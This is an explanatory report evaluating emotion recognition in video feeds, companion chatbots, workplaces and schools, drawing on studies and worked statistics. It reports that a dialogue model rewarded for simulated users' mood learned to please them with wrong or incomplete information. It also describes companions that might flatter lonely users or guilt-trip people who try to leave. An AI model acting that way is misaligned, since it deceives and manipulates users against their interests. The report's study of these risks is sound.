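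## Judging recommender systems that use viewers' faces

A recommender system chooses which videos or posts each user sees. It could use faces to rate a video, by combining the reactions of everyone who watched it, or to rate the state of a single viewer. If 500 people watch a clip of a dog stealing a wedding cake and most of them laugh, the clip is probably funny. But if Ana, one of the 500, doesn't smile, she may have disliked the clip, had a baby asleep on her shoulder or had a terrible day, and the other viewers' reactions don't show which explanation is right.

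BlitzMe's task lies somewhere between these two. It has to predict which videos Ana will enjoy, which depends on her own taste, but it doesn't have to measure how she is doing. It can compare her reactions to different videos, and there is fairly good evidence that this works for funny videos.

Advertisers have used faces to rate items for years. Küster and colleagues describe research suggesting that how fast a viewer's expression of happiness changes affects whether they skip an advert. Another study suggested that showing the brand before a funny scene, rather than after it, may make people want the product more. An advertiser can use these results without knowing anything about the viewers' lives.

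### Recorded reactions to 2,185 videos

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tested how well viewers' faces can be used to rate videos. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of births, funerals, practical jokes, landscapes and other subjects. The English-language survey had 1,332 participants, 568 of them from the United States, and the Japanese survey had 61. After each video, most participants chose which of 34 emotions they had felt and rated the strength of each.

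Human raters and a neural network then labelled the emotions each face seemed to show, which produced 102 numbers per recording. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict, from these numbers, the average emotions that people in the same country reported for a video. They always tested it on a video they had left out of the training.

Predictions from one person's reaction correlated with the average reported experience at .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. Predictions from averaged reactions reached .70 and .80, but these are estimates for very large audiences. The researchers had only about 15 English-language and 6 Japanese recordings per video, so they corrected for the error from averaging so few.

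Some emotions were easier to predict than others. In a model that combined all the countries, the correlations for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise were above .9. But faces distinguished only 12 of the 21 kinds of experience that the researchers found in people's reports. They did not distinguish joy from relief, or sadness from anger. A feed that relied on faces could therefore identify a funny video, but might confuse a video that saddens people with one that angers them.

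The study probably makes faces look more informative than they would be in an ordinary feed. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively and to react so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction because some pilot participants said they had suppressed their reactions. They also chose videos that provoke strong emotions, while many videos in a feed provoke hardly any.

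Most of the analyses, including those behind the .26 and .14, compared one person's face with other people's reports. They measure how well Ana's face predicts what a typical viewer felt, not what Ana felt. One analysis compared people's faces with their own reports. About 70% of the variation in reported feelings that faces could explain was specific to the individual, and the rest was shared with other viewers.

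That is encouraging for an app designed to learn one person's taste, but it is 70% of only the part that faces explained, which may be small. Cowen and colleagues write that they can't determine how accurately faces predict one person's feelings, because they don't know how reliable each person's reports were.

The Japanese results depend on only 61 people, who each watched an average of 274 videos, so a few unusually expressive or reserved participants could have strongly affected them. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expressions. The results may still be correct, but a buyer should want to see the study repeated by people without a product to sell.

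### How much each extra viewer adds

Cowen and colleagues give a formula for how quickly averaging improves the signal. If one reaction carries a share r₁² of the relevant variation in the average facial response, the average of N reactions carries

r_N² = 1 ÷ ((1 − r₁²) ÷ (N × r₁²) + 1)

One reaction carries 14.5% in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. For ten viewers, this gives:

- United States: 0.855 ÷ 1.45 = 0.59, and 1 ÷ 1.59 = 63%
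- Japan: 0.969 ÷ 0.31 = 3.13, and 1 ÷ 4.13 = 24%

These percentages describe how well a small group's faces represent the whole audience's faces. To estimate how well the small group's faces predict the whole audience's feelings, one can multiply the correlation for a very large audience (.70 or .80) by the square root of the percentage. For one viewer, this gives .27 and .14, almost exactly what the researchers observed.

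| Viewers averaged | Share carried, US | Correlation with average feeling, US | Share carried, Japan | Correlation with average feeling, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | .27 | 3.1% | .14 |
| 10 | 63% | .56 | 24% | .39 |
| 100 | 94% | .68 | 76% | .70 |
| Unlimited | 100% | .70 | 100% | .80 |

Reaching 90% would take about 53 American viewers or 281 Japanese ones. A popular video would have that many within minutes, but a new video from an unknown creator might never get them.

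Averaging across viewers helps to rank videos because most influences specific to one viewer at one moment, such as tiredness or a message from a friend, cancel out.

But judging whether Ana is well would require the information that cancels out across viewers. Data from a million viewers of the dog clip instead of 500 would give stronger evidence that it is funny, but wouldn't help explain why she didn't smile.

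Ranking videos by their average scores also can't show whether the audience as a whole is well, because a ranking depends only on differences between videos. If a feed kept all its viewers up an hour too late, their faces might become a little less lively during every video. All the scores would fall together, and the ranking would stay the same.

Optimizing a feed for facial expression scores can weaken the link between those scores and what people feel, and averaging over more faces doesn't prevent this.

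### Adjusting for how strongly people express emotion

A model that Cowen and colleagues trained on American reactions could not usefully predict reported feelings in Japan until they adjusted for the intensity of people's expressions. They normalized each of the 102 facial measures within each country by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The table shows how well averaged faces predicted average reported feelings before and after this adjustment.

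| Trained in | Tested in | Before normalizing | After normalizing | Model trained and tested in the same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Japan | .01 | .67 | .80 |
| Japan | United States | .54 | .61 | .70 |

As an invented example, suppose that smile intensity averages 40 points in the United States, with a standard deviation of 20, and 20 points in Japan, with a standard deviation of 10. A Japanese viewer's smile of 35 points is 0.25 standard deviations below the American average but 1.5 above the Japanese average. A model trained on Americans would misclassify this delighted viewer as unimpressed.

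The actual differences varied by emotion. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan, while no expression was more than 15% stronger in Japan. Normalizing made almost no difference between the United States, Canada and the European countries.

Cowen and colleagues conclude that facial expressions largely mean the same thing in these cultures and differ mainly in intensity. The results support this for people who watch videos alone and have been asked to be expressive. They are weaker evidence about polite smiles, because people had little reason to smile politely in that setting.

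Normalizing requires recordings from each population, and a developer has to decide which population a user belongs to. Someone who grew up in Osaka and lives in Chicago could get a different score for the same smile depending on that decision. Normalizing also sets every country's average to zero, so a company can't use the scores to tell whether its Japanese users are happier than its American ones.

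### What large platforms measure now

Large platforms mainly use signals from what people do and how they answer surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven major platforms. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, like, comment or keep watching. They have a strong commercial reason to do so. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

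Platforms adjust these predictions with other signals. Quality scores lower the ranking of spam and clickbait, and controls such as "see less like this" let users object, though most of these controls are used by at most a few percent of users. Five of the seven platforms also asked users about individual posts and trained models to predict everyone else's answers. Instagram, for example, has asked whether a reel was entertaining or funny. One platform said its predicted answers typically correlated with real answers at only about .2.

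Facebook now uses one of these surveys to rank its short videos. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the app asks randomly chosen users how well the video they just saw matches their interests. A model then predicts the answer for other users and videos. It was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule it replaced. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

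Survey answers are a better guide to what people want than watch time alone, but a survey can also serve the platform more than the user. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just watched. Someone who can't stop watching late at night could truthfully answer "very likely". The researchers chose this question because it predicted whether users would come back the next day better than asking whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests.

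None of the signals that Cunningham and colleagues describe measures the user's mood, by camera or any other means. The workshop did not cover everything platforms collect, so a large platform could still infer moods. But anyone who claims that a particular feed analyzes its users' faces needs evidence about that feed.

A patent isn't enough to show that a company uses a technology, because companies patent many ideas that they never build. Facebook applied in 2014 for a patent on choosing content according to emotions detected through a device's camera. Spotify received a patent in 2021 that covers inferring a listener's emotional state from speech, then said that it had never used the technology in a product and had no plans to.

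The drawing program that learned from viewers' smiles and the simulated taxi that learned from observers' faces are research prototypes, which show that a method can work at least once. BlitzMe is a released product, but it shows only that a camera-based feed can be built, not that large platforms have adopted one.

### Experiments that changed feeds and measured feelings

For one week in January 2012, Facebook ran an experiment on the emotional tone of feeds, involving 689,003 people. It left out some posts containing positive words from some users' feeds and some posts containing negative words from others'. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as evidence of emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another.

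Users who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words themselves (down 0.1 percentage points) and more negative ones (up 0.04). Reducing negative posts had the opposite effect. No effect was larger than 0.02 standard deviations.

The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. A user whose friends seem subdued may hold back a cheerful post without feeling any worse. Counting words has the same weakness as counting smiles, since people adapt both their words and their smiles to their company.

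Facebook relied on its general data policy instead of asking the users for specific consent. Verma wrote for the journal in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. A company that tested a camera-based feed in the same way would collect data that is much more personal.

Later experiments asked people directly about their wellbeing. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test a change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general wellbeing from a group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the formula for comparing two groups, a company would need about 6,300 people in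 each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran an experiment on about that scale. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five algorithms promoted different kinds of constructive content, such as compassionate posts or news from reliable sources, and a control group kept its usual feeds.

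The algorithms slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. They had no detectable effect on the WHO-5, a five-question wellbeing survey that asks, for example, how often people have felt cheerful or woken up rested. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which would have weakened any effect.

Stray and colleagues also asked people about their experiences on the platforms, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively. People reported slightly worse experiences with the new algorithms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Yet they spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X, so the extra time did not mean they were having a better experience overall.

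The extension also occasionally placed a question in the feed about whether reading the platform that day had made people feel angry, sad or disgusted. The algorithms had no detectable effect on the answers either, possibly because few people responded. A camera could help in principle, since it doesn't need people to respond. But Cowen and colleagues' model could not tell some feelings apart by face, including anger and sadness.

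Users may enjoy a calmer feed even if it doesn't change their wellbeing. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky. Of the three feed algorithms the researchers built, a chronological feed and one designed to diversify content both showed people less contentious material while giving them a positive experience of the platform. Smiles might track this enjoyment more closely than they track WHO-5 scores, but enjoying a platform isn't the same as wellbeing.

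The most surprising result comes from *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a six-week experiment with 664 people that hid posts instead of reordering them. For some of them, a browser extension hid posts and comments that software rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and their loneliness rose by 0.34. Hiding a similar number of randomly chosen posts had no such effect.

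Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut users off from what people around them were discussing and arguing about. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where feeds are organized around topics instead of personal ties. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. For comparison, two studies in which people gave up Facebook before an election found improvements of 0.09 and 0.06.

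The experiment had no cameras, but it shows how a face score could mislead. If insults make people frown, hiding them would probably improve the score from the first day. The loneliness might take several weeks to develop, and people might feel it mostly when they aren't looking at the feed. A developer who watched only the face score would then keep a filter that was making users worse off.

### What a face score would add to a survey

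Surveys reach few people, interrupt them, and give results that depend on the wording. Participants in the workshop often got different answers when they asked whether a post angered the user and when they asked whether it would anger people in general. Users also tend to choose four or five on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good videos from very good ones. A camera could record a reaction to every video without interrupting anyone and show which second of the video caused it.

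Developers who want to know how a video makes people feel on average can ask viewers in a survey, and the survey's average gets closer to the true average as more people answer. Scoring more faces only gives a better estimate of the average facial reaction, which correlates with the average feeling at .70 in the American data. Even with unlimited viewers, faces would therefore leave about half the variation in average feeling between videos unexplained (.70² = .49).

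The averaging formula shows how few survey answers it might take to do as well. Suppose that one person's answer carries 20% of the variation in the average feeling, a figure invented for illustration. Four answers would then carry

1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ (4 × 0.2) + 1) = 50%

which is slightly more than any number of faces could provide. For amusement, where faces do much better, a correlation of .9 corresponds to 81%, and it would take about 17 answers to match it. A face score is therefore most useful for funny videos that have had viewers but hardly any survey answers.

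Platforms would also have to show that faces add something to the signals they already have. People who laugh at a video probably also watch it to the end and share it. Suppose a platform's current model correlates with survey answers at .20, as one in the workshop did, and a face score does too. If the two were uncorrelated, combining them would raise the correlation with survey answers to .28. If they correlated with each other at .50, it would rise only to .23. To get that gain, the platform would have to persuade people to leave their cameras on, and those who agreed might not be typical users.

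Küster and colleagues wrote in 2020 that facial analysis had not yet been shown to improve predictions of what consumers do. A platform could test for such an improvement by asking a random sample of consenting users about videos they have just watched, then predicting their answers with and without the face score. It should test funny, sad and informative videos separately, because better predictions for funny videos could hide a lack of improvement for the others.

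There is even less reason to prefer a camera for judging how a viewer is doing. In the BeWell trial, facial measures barely improved predictions of depression when the researchers already knew a person's earlier symptom scores. To learn whether a new feed is good for people, a platform could ask a random sample of users the five WHO-5 questions every few months and compare those on the new feed with a control group that kept the old one.

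## Judging companion chatbots that respond to inferred mood

A companion chatbot is a program that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Unlike a video feed, it can ask users how they are and use the answer in its next sentence. It may also estimate their mood from their words, their tone of voice or, if a camera is on, their face. A developer can use that estimate to change a reply, choose among several replies, or train the model that writes them.

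A mistake about a user's mood spreads further when a developer trains a model on it than when the software only uses it to adjust a reply. If the software mistakes a tired user for a bored one and shortens an explanation, the user can ask for more, but training a model on that mistake shortens explanations for every user. The effect remains after the developer removes the mood detector, so an evaluator who finds no voice or face analysis in an app can't rule out that somebody trained its model to improve moods.

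### Changing a reply while the user reads it

In *Aura*, Schuchert and Holz (2026) describe a chatbot that watches the user through a webcam and can change its style mid-reply. A neural network scores the face for six emotions and neutrality, and the program converts these scores into four states: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. If signs of confusion persist, the next sentence may offer an example or use simpler words. If the user seems bored, the chatbot condenses the rest of its reply.

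The researchers set the rules for these changes in advance, using about 25,000 sessions that GPT-4o invented. The program gained reward when the imaginary user was engaged and lost it when they were in one of the other three states. Real users' faces then determined which style the chatbot used, but did not train it further.

Twenty people, mostly students, used Aura, GPT-4o and an unmodified Llama 3 model to learn the difference between easily confused concepts. Conversations averaged 73 seconds with Aura, 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama 3, and 11 of the 20 participants ranked Aura first. They also thought their understanding had improved more with Aura than with Llama 3. But they answered 89% to 90% of the test questions correctly with all three systems, so they may have felt that they learned more without doing so. The test was easy, though, so it could have hidden a small difference.

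The study doesn't show that the camera was responsible for Aura's advantages. Participants praised its short answers, and a version that switched styles at random, or always kept its answers short, might have done as well. Schuchert and Holz asked participants how pleasant and engaging the tasks were, but didn't measure their wellbeing.

Other systems use the estimate to choose among finished replies. Schuchert and Holz cite See and Manning (2021), whose method predicts how dissatisfied a user will be and ranks the candidate replies by that prediction. As with the highest-scoring video out of 100, the top-ranked reply's score will tend to be too optimistic.

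### Training on the user's next emotion

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes LUSTER, a text chatbot trained to find information and make bookings. A developer could train a companion chatbot with the same kind of reward, although LUSTER isn't a companion itself.

During training, the model writes several replies to the same message. Another program simulates the user, responding to each reply and expressing an emotion. Positive emotions earn +1, neutral ones 0 and negative ones −1. The researchers then subtract the group's average from each score and divide the result by the group's standard deviation.

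Suppose four replies receive rewards of +1, +1, +1 and 0. Subtracting the average (0.75) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives each pleasing reply +0.58 and the neutral one −1.73. Training therefore discourages a reply that left the user calm, because the alternatives pleased them more. This may be reasonable when someone is booking a table. But if a user has quarrelled with their sister, the most helpful reply may be that they owe her an apology, which few people are pleased to hear.

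Feng and colleagues compared combinations of rewards in 3,000 simulated conversations per system. Mood is the average emotion score, from −1 to +1, and errors are details the reply left out or invented.

| Training | Tasks completed | Simulated mood | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Emotion labels, no reward | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion labels and mood reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
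| Emotion labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Emotion labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Rewarding mood alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to please the simulated user even by giving it wrong or incomplete information. But when they repeated the experiment with a different language model, the mood reward raised task completion from 47.2% to 49.8%. Rewarding mood therefore doesn't always make a chatbot less useful, but developers have to check whether it does so in their own system.

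Paid crowdworkers then tried the version trained on both rewards and rated their feelings after the conversation at an average of 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for the version without emotion training. Each average came from fewer than 100 ratings, and the researchers did not report a statistically significant difference between the two versions. They did not measure wellbeing or test the version trained on mood alone with real people.

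If a companion's developer added up the mood scores over a whole conversation, a user who sends 40 happy messages would earn the model four times as much reward as one who stops after ten, which would favour replies that keep people talking. LUSTER's mood reward avoids this by comparing replies to the same message, and its task reward also favours efficient conversations.

### Training on the quality of the support

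Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, trained a model to give emotional support based on a conversation and still frames from video. Before replying, the model describes what it sees, what the person feels, what has happened to them and what kind of support would suit them. Other AI models score each of these steps and the reply itself, from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = (visual score + emotion score + situation score) ÷ 3 × strategy score × reply score

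If a model scores 0.9 on each of the first three, 0.3 on strategy and 0.5 on the reply, its reward is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. The average of the five scores would be 0.70. A model that recognizes sadness perfectly but responds to it badly therefore earns little reward.

Cheering up the user does not increase this reward, so the model has less incentive to flatter people than one trained on their next emotion. It could still learn to write what the AI judge scores highly.

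Three annotators compared replies from FACES and an earlier system in 450 test cases. They preferred FACES in 75.3% of cases and the earlier system in 14.0%. The researchers cut every reply to 15 words so that length wouldn't influence the choice, but 15 words is very little for someone who needs support. The annotators judged replies to other people, so the study did not measure whether anyone felt better.

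Ren and colleagues also cite RLVER, a system that takes its reward from the emotions of simulated users, so researchers already apply LUSTER's kind of reward to emotional support.

### What companies say they detect and optimize

Hume AI lists digital companions among the uses of its Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), which other companies can build into their products. According to the company's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, the interface measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of speech. *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* adds that the sound and words of the user's speech both guide the reply. Hume AI's face model is a separate product, so a companion built on EVI can respond to mood without a camera.

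Hume AI has described what it optimizes in several ways. In an interview with Marketplace (2024), its founder Alan Cowen hoped for personal assistants optimized for their users' wellbeing. An older product page mentions "happiness and satisfaction", and another uses the phrase "Optimized for user satisfaction through reinforcement learning for human expression." Satisfaction is a different target from wellbeing, because a lonely user may be very satisfied with a chatbot that agrees that all their friends are selfish, even if this leaves the user more isolated.

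The last of these pages offers developers transcripts, expression measurements and satisfaction metrics, but no measure of wellbeing. It also advertises a price of $0.072 a minute, so Hume AI earns more when people talk for longer. A developer who pays for those minutes has a reason to keep conversations short, unless its own income also depends on how long people talk.

Chinese companies also emphasize voice. 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report from an AI conference in July, describes companion robots, toys and teaching software that respond to users' emotions. The social app company Soul showed a voice-first model, and the developer of a teaching program said the program tracks students' states through the sound and meaning of their speech. Noise in the conference hall made the emotion readings less stable, and a radio at home could have the same effect. The companies described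 commercial demand, but the report includes no evidence that their products improve users' wellbeing.

### Companion use and loneliness

Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The researchers point out that loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both.

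According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), young people with comfortable household finances, a safe home and a strong relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with the opposite circumstances.

To see how this could mislead, suppose 200 of 1,000 young people feel unsafe at home. Of those 200, half are lonely and 120 use a companion chatbot. Of the other 800, 10% are lonely and 210 use one. The chatbot has no effect on anyone.

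| | Use a companion | Don't use one |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at home | 120, of whom 60 are lonely | 80, of whom 40 are lonely |
| Safe at home | 210, of whom 21 are lonely | 590, of whom 59 are lonely |
| Total | 330, of whom 81 (25%) are lonely | 670, of whom 99 (15%) are lonely |

Companion users are much more likely to be lonely in this example, although taking their chatbots away would help nobody.

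Gallup also reports that young people who scrolled through online content when they felt lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with someone in person. Yet frequent scrolling through short videos went with greater loneliness and lower wellbeing. This is also only a correlation, but it shows that relief in the moment can accompany lower wellbeing, which bears on how much a mood reading can tell a developer.

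The samples in 14 of the 16 countries came from online panels or similar sources that don't select people at random, so the 33% may not be accurate for all young people. Other surveys aren't directly comparable. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* counts anyone who had used an AI companion at least once, and the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. The center then surveyed 1,000 of these users, so its results can show what they think of their chatbots but not whether they are lonelier than other people.

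A study that follows people over time can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that the researchers also tracked major life events, which matters because a divorce could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. The newspaper concludes that chatbots don't make people less lonely, but its headline makes the stronger claim that they "will just make you lonelier."

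This kind of study can't establish that. The Gallup survey and the 12-month study both observed what people chose to do. Someone whose friendships are slowly fading may turn to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier in September, but would have felt lonelier anyway. To measure the effect of a companion, researchers have to decide at random who gets one.

### Better moods in every conversation, worse months

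Suppose that Leo sees friends on eight evenings a month when he starts using a companion. The chatbot is always available and never cancels, so each month he sees friends on one evening fewer. His mood before a conversation, on a ten-point scale, depends on how often he sees them:

mood before = 4 + 0.25 × evenings with friends

Each conversation then closes half the gap between his mood and 9.

| Month | Evenings with friends | Mood before | Mood after | Improvement |
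|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 7.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 2.25 |

Every conversation makes Leo feel better, and the improvement grows by half over six months. But he now starts each conversation 1.5 points lower than he used to, so if the boost fades within an hour or two, he feels worse than before for most of the day. A developer who measured only the improvement would miss this and conclude that the companion was becoming more effective.

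If the companion had encouraged Leo to call his friends, and he now saw them on ten evenings a month, he would start at 6.5 and gain only 1.25. His gain per conversation would have fallen because his life had improved.

The developer could notice the problem by tracking Leo's mood at the start of each conversation. That wouldn't show what caused it, because he might have lost his job in the second month.

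### The case for comfort and for noticing distress

Leo had friends to lose, but someone who is housebound, or awake with a newborn at four in the morning, may have nobody else to talk to at that moment. If a conversation makes the next hour less miserable and does no harm later, it has done some good, even if life satisfaction doesn't change. Anyone who thinks affect matters in itself should count that relief as a benefit.

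A chatbot may also be easier to approach than a professional, which matters because people have to mention a problem to get help with it. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that 51% of 3,800 people surveyed found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, compared with 49% for healthcare professionals and 37% for psychologists. The share was highest for people close to them. The survey doesn't show that the chatbots gave good advice.

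A chatbot that notices distress could offer help to users who would not have asked for it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are in serious distress, and a detector flags 30 of them along with 95 people who are fine. Only 24% of its warnings are correct. If the chatbot responds by asking how the person is, the 95 mistakes do little harm, and 30 people get a chance to say that they are struggling. The same detector would be unacceptable if the chatbot contacted the families of the people flagged. The detector also misses 20 people in distress, so the chatbot still has to respond properly when someone with a cheerful voice writes that they can't go on.

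Ren and colleagues warn against using their model for crises or therapy without professional supervision, and recommend safety screening and referral to professionals. A companion chatbot that detects despair and only tries to lift the user's mood may delay the help the user needs.

### What an evaluator should require

The developer should first disclose which signals the product uses to infer mood and what each estimate changes. This disclosure has to cover training, including any rewards that a supplier used before the developer bought the model. If the product analyzes users' faces, the developer should show that it works better with the camera on than off.

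Next, the evaluator should ask for a trial that randomly assigns people to one of three groups: the companion as sold, the same companion without mood-based replies or training, and no companion. Comparing the first two groups shows what responding to mood adds, and comparing the last two shows what the companion does without that feature.

The trial should last at least six months, since Leo's first few weeks would have looked fine. Researchers should ask about loneliness, sleep, time spent with other people and overall wellbeing when participants aren't using the app. They should also keep surveying people who stop using it, because some may have left because they felt better and others because the app upset them.

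In the experiment that hid toxic posts, anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, a study needs about 700 people in each. With three groups and 30% of participants dropping out, the developer would have to recruit about 3,000 people.

An average can hide serious harm to a minority. If wellbeing falls by 0.5 standard deviations in 10% of users and rises by 0.06 in the rest, the average change is almost zero. The developer should plan in advance to report results separately for people who were lonely at the start, and recruit enough of them for a reliable estimate.

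Researchers need separate questions to measure dependence on a companion chatbot. Gallup's measure of attachment to digital devices combines time on a person's most-used platform, going online in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone. Researchers could ask the same about a chatbot, and also ask whether users have tried to cut down and failed.

Testers should also check how the chatbot responds when a user tries to leave. They can say goodbye in several hundred conversations, some cheerful and some sad, and record how often the chatbot lets them go and how often it pleads, tries to make them feel guilty or raises a new subject. Running the same test on the version without mood-based training would show whether that training makes leaving harder.

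Finally, the evaluator should check how the product handles distress, using conversations that clinicians have written or reviewed. Some should combine desperate words with a calm voice or a smile. The evaluator should report how often the chatbot misses distress, how often it detects distress that isn't there, and whether it helps the person reach someone who can intervene.

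## Judging emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the law on it

Workers and pupils can't avoid emotion recognition as easily as users of a companion chatbot, who can delete the app. A worker may have to change jobs to avoid an employer's mood-reading camera, and a pupil may have no way to avoid one at all. Workers and pupils also have more to lose from a mistake. When a video feed misreads a face, the user sees a dull clip, but an employer who relies on a misreading may pass someone over for promotion.

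### Smiling for an employer

Many jobs require people to manage their feelings, which researchers call emotional labour. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) distinguishes surface acting, in which a worker changes only their expression, from deep acting, in which they try to change the feeling too. It cites research linking emotional labour to stress, burnout and lower job satisfaction. An employer who rewards workers for facial expressions that a system scores as happy could therefore increase emotional labour and make workers less happy, even as they smile more.

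AI interviews are so common in South Korea that job coaches often rehearse them with clients, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*.

Performed smiles also make the score less informative. Suppose face scores correlate at .30 with how workers feel, and the workers then start smiling for the camera, some much more than others. If this extra smiling varies as much as the original scores did and is unrelated to how they feel, the correlation falls to .30 ÷ √2 = .21. But the average score rises, so the employer may conclude that morale has improved.

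### Patents and a product on sale

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a column reprinted from the Financial Times, describes a prototype that the office company WeWork once built to track moods in its buildings but never rolled out. An uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high score. As evidence of current interest, the column cites patent filings by Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta rather than a study of workers. Microsoft's filing covers body language and expressions in meetings, while Amazon's and Nvidia's cover inferring emotions from sound.

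Boyd and Andalibi analyzed 86 patent applications for workplace emotion recognition. The applicants claimed their software could reveal people's internal states, including ones they were trying to hide, and many treated its estimates as fact. They proposed using the estimates to decide whether to hire people, fire them or call the police. Most applicants said little or nothing about their training data.

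The Daily Upside's *Snap Patent Brings Emotion Detection to Workplace Surveillance* reports on a patent from the company behind Snapchat. The patent suggests laying off underperforming employees and promoting those with a positive attitude towards customers. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees lays off the 100 with the lowest scores from such software, and the scores correlate at .30 with employees' real attitudes. If both follow a normal distribution, only about 22 of those 100 will be among the 100 employees with the worst attitudes, compared with ten if names were drawn at random. The other 78 would be laid off wrongly even by the company's own standard.

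Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring, told the columnist that such cameras could be useful if employers didn't use them for "negative feedback". That is hard to guarantee when promotions are scarce, because promoting the people who smile most means passing over the others.

People can already use MorphCast, a program that rates emotions from facial expressions. The journalist Ellen Cushing let it analyze her face during a meeting with her boss, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. It rated her generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The labels are supposed to describe her state of mind. The program doesn't try to change these ratings, but a manager who ran meetings to raise the "interested" score would be optimizing it.

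Cushing's trial shows what the output looks like but doesn't test whether it is right. Most people try to look interested when their boss is talking, so a bored but polite employee could get the same label. Even real interest in a meeting is weak evidence of wellbeing. Companies that sell workplace emotion monitoring claim that it reduces absenteeism, promotes wellbeing and raises productivity, but Boyd and Andalibi found that these claims need verification. Tech Brew likewise reports that workplace AI surveillance is spreading before there is strong evidence that it improves work.

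### A classroom system built into Moodle

Luján-Mora (2025) describes a system that detects students' emotions within Moodle, a widely used online learning platform. It uses federated learning, in which each student's device processes their data and helps train a shared model without sending the raw data to a central server. The system is meant to help teachers respond to students' emotions and so improve students' engagement, results and wellbeing.

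Of the labels the model assigned, 87% matched the reference labels (precision), and the model found 85% of the reference labels (recall). If annotators supplied the reference labels, the 87% measures how often the model agreed with the annotators, not how often it was right about what the students felt.

Precision, the share of a detector's warnings that are correct, also depends on how common each emotion is. Suppose a confusion detector has 87% precision and 85% recall on recordings in which students are confused half the time. It finds 85% of the confused moments and wrongly flags about 13% of the others. If those rates held in a real lesson where students were confused 10% of the time, only 43% of its warnings would be correct.

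Luján-Mora also reports that participation rose by 15% and average academic performance by 12%. These are useful outcomes, but neither measures wellbeing, and the emotion labels may not have caused them. Students may contribute more because they know software is monitoring them, or because the platform is new. Teachers may pay closer attention to a class during a trial.

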